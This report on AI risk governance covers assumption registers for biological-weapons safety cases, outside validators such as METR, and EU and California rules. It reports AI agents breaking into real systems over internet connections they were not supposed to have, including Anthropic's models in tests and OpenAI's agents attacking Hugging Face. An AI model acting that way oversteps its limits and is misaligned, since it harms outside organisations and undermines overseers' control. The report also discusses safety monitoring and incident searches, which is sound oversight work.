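| | Internal fault | Unchecked external premise |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | A flag turned off filters and logs | Many vendors could not screen out dangerous applicants |
| How to detect it | Send a harmless test prompt that should set off the filter through every platform, and check that the filter blocks and records it | Inspect a sample of vendors' hiring records, or send them test applicants |
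| How to correct it | Restore the filters and logs | Set a vetting standard, or limit what contractors can reach |

Weak vetting would have mattered less if the filters had been on, because a dangerous contractor would have faced roughly the same barrier as a member of the public. Good vetting would likewise have made the missing filters matter less. Anthropic's February report described tests of whether the filters worked equally well on every platform, but it did not treat the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. Restoring the filters does not improve vendors' screening, and the stolen access key shows that contractors could get round restrictions in other ways.

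Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed on the platforms during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

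This is good evidence about ordinary contractors but weaker evidence about someone who joined a vendor to get access. If such a person had taken a red-teaming job, their conversations would be among the 378, most of which staff did not read. Finding no concerning transcripts in a random sample of 30 is still compatible, at the 95% level, with about 34 among the 378. Even reading all of them might not identify such a person, because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions.

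Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning, like P2, relies on the assumption that an attacker needs long guidance, which Anthropic had been unsure of in February.

A rough calculation supports Anthropic's conclusion about chance hires. If P1's 20 attackers were spread randomly among eight billion people, the chance that 50,000 contractors included one would be about 1 in 8,000. The chance would be much higher if attackers knew about the access and applied for the work.

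Anthropic concluded more broadly that there were probably other, similar problems it did not know about. When a premise review finds that one entry is false, the reviewers should likewise look for other entries that rest on the same kind of evidence, such as a contractor's or supplier's own account of its checks.

### What changed between February and August 2026

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. Its ratings were higher in three areas than those in Anthropic's February report.

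| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings (February: sabotage) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known weapons to "low", because it had not known about the contractor gap when it published the original. This is good practice, since readers would otherwise have thought that the risk rose between the two reports, when in fact the company had underestimated it the first time.

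The misalignment rating rose for a different reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" to reflect its uncertainty. thezvi thinks "very low" would have been misleading and leans towards calling the risk "medium". As he points out, the labels seem to have no strict definitions, so readers can tell that the estimated risk rose but not by how much.

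METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests of this ability could no longer detect improvements, which made a confident rating harder to defend.

The August report also reveals some internal disagreement. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented anything. The model's 24-minute review called the section candid, but said that one part was more reassuring than the evidence justified and that Anthropic should have published some account of an incident it had removed entirely. The review also revealed that senior staff had argued for and against raising the rating.

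Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, adding that some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. But a Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest when reviewing an assessment of Claude models, as the review acknowledged. Anthropic's policy separately requires internal feedback to go to the chief executive before approval, and to the board and the trust afterwards.

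In its own register, the hypothetical developer should record each dissenter's argument and what evidence would settle it, not just that views differed. If one biologist thinks P2 is false because AI agents could do most of a novice's planning, recording that argument means the next review can compare it with the results of the novice tests.

### A review prompted by another developer's incident

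In late July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its past tests for similar behaviour. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems over internet connections they were not supposed to have. thezvi criticises Anthropic for noticing these incidents only after events elsewhere prompted it to look back.

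The search covered 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of test this number included, and whether the company could now say there had been no other incidents. A review record should include answers to such questions, because three incidents across all tests ever run would mean something different from three in a limited sample.

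Anthropic made further changes after the search. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also extended its monitoring to most other uses of AI agents inside the company.

Because the incidents happened on systems run by outside organisations, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. As in the contractor case, the company had relied on outsiders' precautions. A commitment makes the expected precautions explicit, but Anthropic still needs to check whether the testers follow them.

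This kind of review suits an assumption register. A developer can learn from another company's incident without having one itself, and the incident may reveal a premise that the whole industry shares. The hypothetical developer could add an event trigger to each entry. If a similar premise failed at another company, the entry's owner would have to check within ten days whether the same failure could have happened at the developer.

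### Copied text, moving thresholds and ignored alarms

A review can end up copying the last one. Anthropic said in an earlier document that it manually vetted users exempt from its filters, examining their organisation's legitimacy and security practices. The February report again listed manual vetting among the safeguards. That may have been accurate for customers who had applied for an exemption, but not for the contractors, whom the filters did not cover and whom Anthropic had not vetted itself.

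Wording repeated from an earlier report may still be right if nothing has changed. thezvi found that the August report's discussion of filters mostly repeated earlier reports, although almost all of the 186-page document was new. To check whether repeated wording is still justified, the hypothetical developer could require either new evidence for each entry or a reason the old evidence is still good enough. Someone should also confirm that each safeguard is running. Anthropic discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

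A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. On 26 May 2026, the company changed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models do not meet the new threshold. It also says that they may give such attackers significant uplift, which suggests they might well have met the old one.

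Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. thezvi accepts it as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways AI could help. On 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research. Under the revision, a company whose overall pace of progress is steady or slowing would not cross the threshold, even if its progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that only an actual acceleration would suggest runaway progress.

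Both changes may be improvements. Anthropic publishes its revisions with reasons, so outsiders can at least see what has changed. But thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless, which would defeat the purpose of agreeing on a response in advance. He would allow changes only on much stronger grounds, especially when a decision is pending. The hypothetical developer's rule would require it to finish any pending reassessment before changing a threshold.

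A company can also prepare for a threshold before deciding whether its models have reached it. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automated research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. But it still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for its more capable models, so the disputed judgement mattered less.

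An accurate alarm can also have no effect. Anthropic's higher misalignment rating did not commit it to any particular response, and Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of risk reports since April 2026, but had not used it for the August report. Anthropic did tighten its controls that month, and neither fact shows that it made the wrong decision, but an outsider cannot tell which result would have forced it to act.

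The hypothetical developer can prevent this by setting a default that applies when nobody makes a decision. For P4, it could write into the register that if the review group has not recorded a decision within five working days of a trigger, only vetted users can ask advanced biology questions until the group records one. Managers could still keep the model fully available, but they would have to record their names and reasons.

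## Who should do the monitoring

The hypothetical developer does most of its own monitoring. It chooses the indicators, reads them, decides whether a premise has failed and picks the response. Only P1 has an outside validator. The work consists of four jobs, and different organisations may be better at each:

- collecting data, such as the number of attempts or the scores of free models;
- judging what the data means for the safety case;
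- validating that judgement, which means checking it independently;
- ordering a response, such as restricting the model.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it wants | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their own users, models and safeguards; public information | To sell their models without causing a disaster | Changes to their own products |
| Regulators | Whatever the law makes companies report | Compliance, and no disaster on their watch | Information, penalties and sometimes withdrawal |
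| Government AI institutes | Open-weight models; closed models by agreement | Reliable knowledge for their governments, and continued access | Usually nothing |
| Independent evaluators | What developers show them; public information | Accurate findings, a good reputation and continued access | Only what their contracts allow |
| Industry bodies | What their members share | Rules that their members can accept | At most, conditions of membership |

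No organisation in the table has access to the data for all five premises. A developer can measure how long it takes to fix jailbreaks in its own models (P4), but it knows little about DNA orders (P5).

Whoever judges the data must know the safety case. A fall in DNA screening from 90% to 85% matters more to a developer that relies mainly on screening than to one that relies mainly on its filter. Validation needs someone who can see the evidence and does not benefit from a particular result. Only the developer or a regulator can order a restriction, so an evaluator that finds a failed premise can do little more than report it.

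### European rules on outside information

The closest thing to a legal duty to watch external premises is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter covers models that EU law treats as capable of causing large-scale, or "systemic", harm. The Code is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling models.

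A developer that signs the Code commits to gathering "model-independent information" when it analyses each risk. The suggested methods include studying the capabilities of competing models, searching incident databases, forecasting and consulting experts. The developer decides which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them.

Before releasing a model, the developer must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The hypothetical developer could meet this requirement by listing the tipping points of P1 to P5. If one of those conditions occurs, or something else materially undermines the justification, the developer must update the report.

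These commitments come close to an assumption register, but they do not require an indicator, a numerical trigger or a named owner for each condition. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office.

A developer must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, but it can skip this if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed. All five premises in the register can fail even if the model does not change. The duty to update after a material change would still apply, but a developer would know it had to act only if it was monitoring the outside world.

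Monitoring after release focuses on the model itself, although the suggested methods include watching public forums and known malware. Another clause, on changes in the "risk landscape", covers the effect of the developer's model on the outside world. For example, this clause requires a developer to report a new training technique that makes it much easier to spread training across many sites, but not a rise in the number of attackers.

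One exemption in the Code depends on a premise like P3. A developer need not follow the commitment to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. An inaccurate comparison could therefore remove a safeguard, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run the comparison.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. A developer that reviews its framework only once a year could go most of that year without examining the failure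 of P3.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company will revisit it, including any criteria that trigger an update, but does not expressly require the developer to monitor attackers, competing models or defenders. A developer could include the triggers from its register among those criteria. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, so a voluntary trigger would become enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to promise as few triggers as possible.

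The law limits arguments from marginal risk. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but the exclusion would not cover answers available only from an open-weight model. If P3 failed, the developer would still have to manage the risk from its own model.

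Incident reports would reveal little about P1. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon would not usually meet the definition, which covers events such as actual catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
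|---|---|---|
| Outside information | Signatories must gather it when analysing a risk | No express duty |
| Scheduled review | Framework every 12 months; model reports every six months, with exceptions | Framework every year |
| Review after a change | Required if the justification is materially undermined | According to criteria the developer sets |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
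| Continuous monitoring of every external premise | Not required | Not required |

Companies operating in other states also need to check New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which concerns audits. Congress could replace some of these rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

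California will also do some monitoring of its own. From 2027, its emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. Its technology department must study recent developments every year, but only to recommend changes to the definitions in the law. Neither agency has to estimate how many people are trying to make a weapon or how many DNA orders suppliers check.

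### What institutes and industry bodies do

UK AISI and CAISI already collect some of the data that P3 needs, but their results can arrive after a model's weights are due, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.3. The institutes choose which models to test and which tests to run, so a developer with an unusual premise cannot assume that they will cover that premise.

They also test closed models with the companies' cooperation. This gives them knowledge that outsiders lack but makes them dependent on the companies they assess. Their tests can also go wrong. Anthropic acknowledges an incident that UK AISI reported from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

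The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes work on safety practices and gives its members a way to share information about threats, so it is a natural place for them to combine their findings on attackers for P1. But it cannot make a member restrict a model, and it has no access to the records of non-members.

Industry bodies also tend to measure what reflects well on their members. The gene synthesis consortium, for example, reports its members' capacity, but monitoring P5 requires the share of orders checked. An outside body should choose the measure even if the industry supplies the data.

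### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far on outside validation. They mainly cover risks from the models themselves, but they show what a reviewer can find with different levels of access.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had an unredacted copy of the report and other materials. It thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published two reviews and an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can see how the argument changed before it became final.

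METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. P2 has a similar weakness because it relies on interviews with biologists. A validator could ask for trials with novices instead of checking only whether the developer had summarised the interviews correctly.

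The next reviewers had less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

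In a later, much deeper investigation, METR received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. It cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

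With this access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models covered in the August report had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Similarly, an indicator can reach its trigger while the premise still holds. Validators should therefore check separately whether the indicator has reached the trigger and whether the premise has failed. Otherwise a developer could use a low estimate of risk as a reason to ignore the trigger.

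Readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Preparing for a review can also reveal problems before the reviewers read anything. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a set that its search after the Hugging Face attack had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in by its models, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

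Full reviews are too slow for the premises that can fail fastest. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the date the August report described, and P3 could have failed by then. For a premise like this, a validator should check the developer's testing method in advance and then confirm individual results within days.

### Employee-level access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR will not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

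The restriction on customer data limits what a validator can check for P1, because evidence that someone intends to make a weapon is likely to be in that person's conversations with the model. A validator that cannot read these conversations can check the developer's counting method but not whether the developer classified a particular case correctly. The validator of P1 would need an exception for suspected attempts, with legal safeguards for the users.

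Anthropic's other partners have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. P1 to P5 all concern biological weapons, so a reviewer on SecureBio's terms could find one of them false and be unable to publish the finding if Anthropic refused approval. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

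Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

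Gyges wrote this before Anthropic published the new terms, some of which address the problem. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. The METR team also works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, although companies let it use their models for free. Its November review shows that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

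The objection about authority still stands. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners can rely on a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR can publish a warning but cannot order Anthropic to restrict a model.

Staffing is also a practical limit. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, an automated first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination. Six people working 1,800 hours a year would need about 14 years to read them, even at one minute each. Anthropic used Claude for this stage. An outside team would also have to use samples or AI tools, and it should avoid relying only on tools from the company it is checking.

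### Three ways to divide the work

One option is for developers to do everything except enforcement. They know which premises their arguments depend on, and they can act quickly on bad news: the hypothetical developer can restrict access in two days, whereas a regulator might first have to request the evidence. This option also keeps responsibility with the company that profits from the model, which was the original purpose of safety cases.

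A developer loses money when it finds that an important premise has failed. It can also overlook a fault for a long time without meaning to hide it, as Anthropic did when its biological filters were off for contractors. A developer can meet the Code's requirements on responsibility partly by giving risk monitoring to an executive who is not also in charge of research or products. Separating the roles this way is only a partial remedy, because the executive still works for the same company.

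With a shared public baseline, a public body would collect the data instead of individual companies. It would publish regular estimates of the number of attempts, the abilities of open-weight models and the share of DNA orders checked, and every developer would use them. These facts are the same for everyone, and a company could no longer pick the estimate that suited it. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers look for assumptions that several governance proposals share, because a false one could undermine them all. The same reasoning supports public spending to monitor premises that appear in several safety cases.

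A single public tester would also avoid duplicated work, a risk that Ziosi and colleagues see across AI risk management. Suppose 12 strong open-weight models appear each year and a good test of one takes ten staff-days. Five developers who each tested every model would spend 600 staff-days a year in total, while a single public tester would spend 120.

But if the public tester made a mistake, every safety case that used its result would be wrong. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. Two testers whose errors were independent would both miss it only 1% of the time, and their work would take 240 staff-days in total. A third would reduce the chance to 0.1% but add another 120 staff-days. Two testers therefore seem a reasonable compromise, if they use different tasks and do not copy each other's methods.

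METR has already tried a common assessment on another subject, the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Competing developers can therefore cooperate with the same assessor, at least when participation is voluntary. A public baseline for P1 would be harder because some of the evidence belongs to police and intelligence agencies.

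A mixed system gives each job to an organisation that has the knowledge or power to do it. Public bodies and independent testers collect most of the shared facts, and developers judge what those facts mean for their own safety cases. Outsiders check those judgements, and regulators can overrule a developer that fails to respond.

The main danger is delay. Suppose P3's result passes from an institute to the developer, then to a validator, then to a regulator, and each step adds two weeks. The lead time would rise from 4 months to about 5.5, and the trigger would have to fall from 60 to 54 (80 − (4 × 5.5) − 4). The developer should therefore start responding as soon as it receives the first result, while the validator checks it.

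With that condition, the mixed system is the best of the three for the example register. Developer ownership relies too much on a company that has a reason to ignore problems, and a public baseline is not enough by itself to determine what any company should do.

### A proposed allocation of P1 to P5

The table is a proposal. No current law divides the work this way, and several of the organisations would have to take on new tasks.

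| Premise | Collects the data | Judges what it means | Validates the judgement | Orders a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: Number of attempts | Police and security agencies; developers' threat teams, through a shared body | Head of threat intelligence | University centre that studies terrorism | Chief executive |
| P2: Need for sustained help | A laboratory that several developers pay jointly | Head of biosecurity research | Biosecurity evaluator that can publish without approval | Chief executive |
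| P3: No equally useful unsafeguarded model | Two government AI institutes, using different private tests | Head of evaluations | Independent evaluator that repeats some of the tests | Chief executive; governments, for wider defences |
| P4: Jailbreaks short-lived | The developer's safeguards team and outside testers | Head of safeguards | Evaluator with employee-level access | Head of safeguards, within two days |
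| P5: Defenders keep their present level of protection | A public agency that surveys suppliers and places test orders | Head of biosecurity policy | Public auditor | Chief executive; governments, for suppliers |

In every row, a regulator should be able to restrict the model if the developer has reached a trigger but made no decision. The Commission's power to recall models is the nearest existing example. For P3 and P5, restricting the model may achieve little, so governments would have to pay for better defences or require screening.

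The developer should be most involved in monitoring P4, because a jailbreak can matter within days. P2 is the easiest to neglect, because trials with novices are expensive and also benefit the competitors of the company that pays for them. Sharing the cost among developers would help, but the laboratory running the trials should agree in advance to publish its main result even if the developers dislike it.

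### Secrecy and competition law

Some data would help attackers if it became public. A list of DNA suppliers that failed a test order would show them where to buy. The public agency could publish the overall percentage of suppliers that failed, give the names to the authorities and let the suppliers correct the problem. For P1, the shared body could publish the number of groups without describing their plans.

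Both legal texts offer ways to limit secrecy. SB 53 requires a developer that removes information from a published document to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires the redactions. The hypothetical developer could follow both practices and let its validators publish a one-word status for each premise (holds, triggered, failed or unknown) even when the evidence has to stay secret.

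Sharing data between competitors can also raise questions under competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals on matters such as prices and supply. An agreement that every company will withdraw its biology features when P3 fails could look like an agreement to limit supply, even if its purpose is safety. Exchanging technical details of a jailbreak is probably a smaller concern. It is safer for an independent body to collect the data and publish totals, and for each company to decide its own response. The companies should still take legal advice before they start, because they could otherwise use the fear of breaking the law as an excuse to share nothing.

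### Premises that nobody owns

Dividing the work makes it easier for each organisation to assume that another is watching. The paid laboratory services in the scanning example could be missed this way. AI institutes test models, the DNA industry watches DNA orders, and developers watch their own users. A new company that carries out experiments for private customers might concern all of them without any of them being responsible for monitoring it.

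A reorganisation can also remove an owner. Narayanan and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk, which gave some of the work to its Superalignment team. OpenAI has since disbanded that team. If a similar reorganisation removed the hypothetical developer's head of biosecurity policy, there might be nobody to repeat the survey for P5.

The developer that relies on a premise should be responsible for monitoring it until another organisation agrees in writing to collect the data. The agreement should give the dates on which results are due. If a result is more than a month late, or the person responsible leaves and nobody takes over, the register should list the premise as unknown and the developer should start a review. For the laboratory services, the head of biosecurity research would keep contacting the companies until a public agency agreed to take over.
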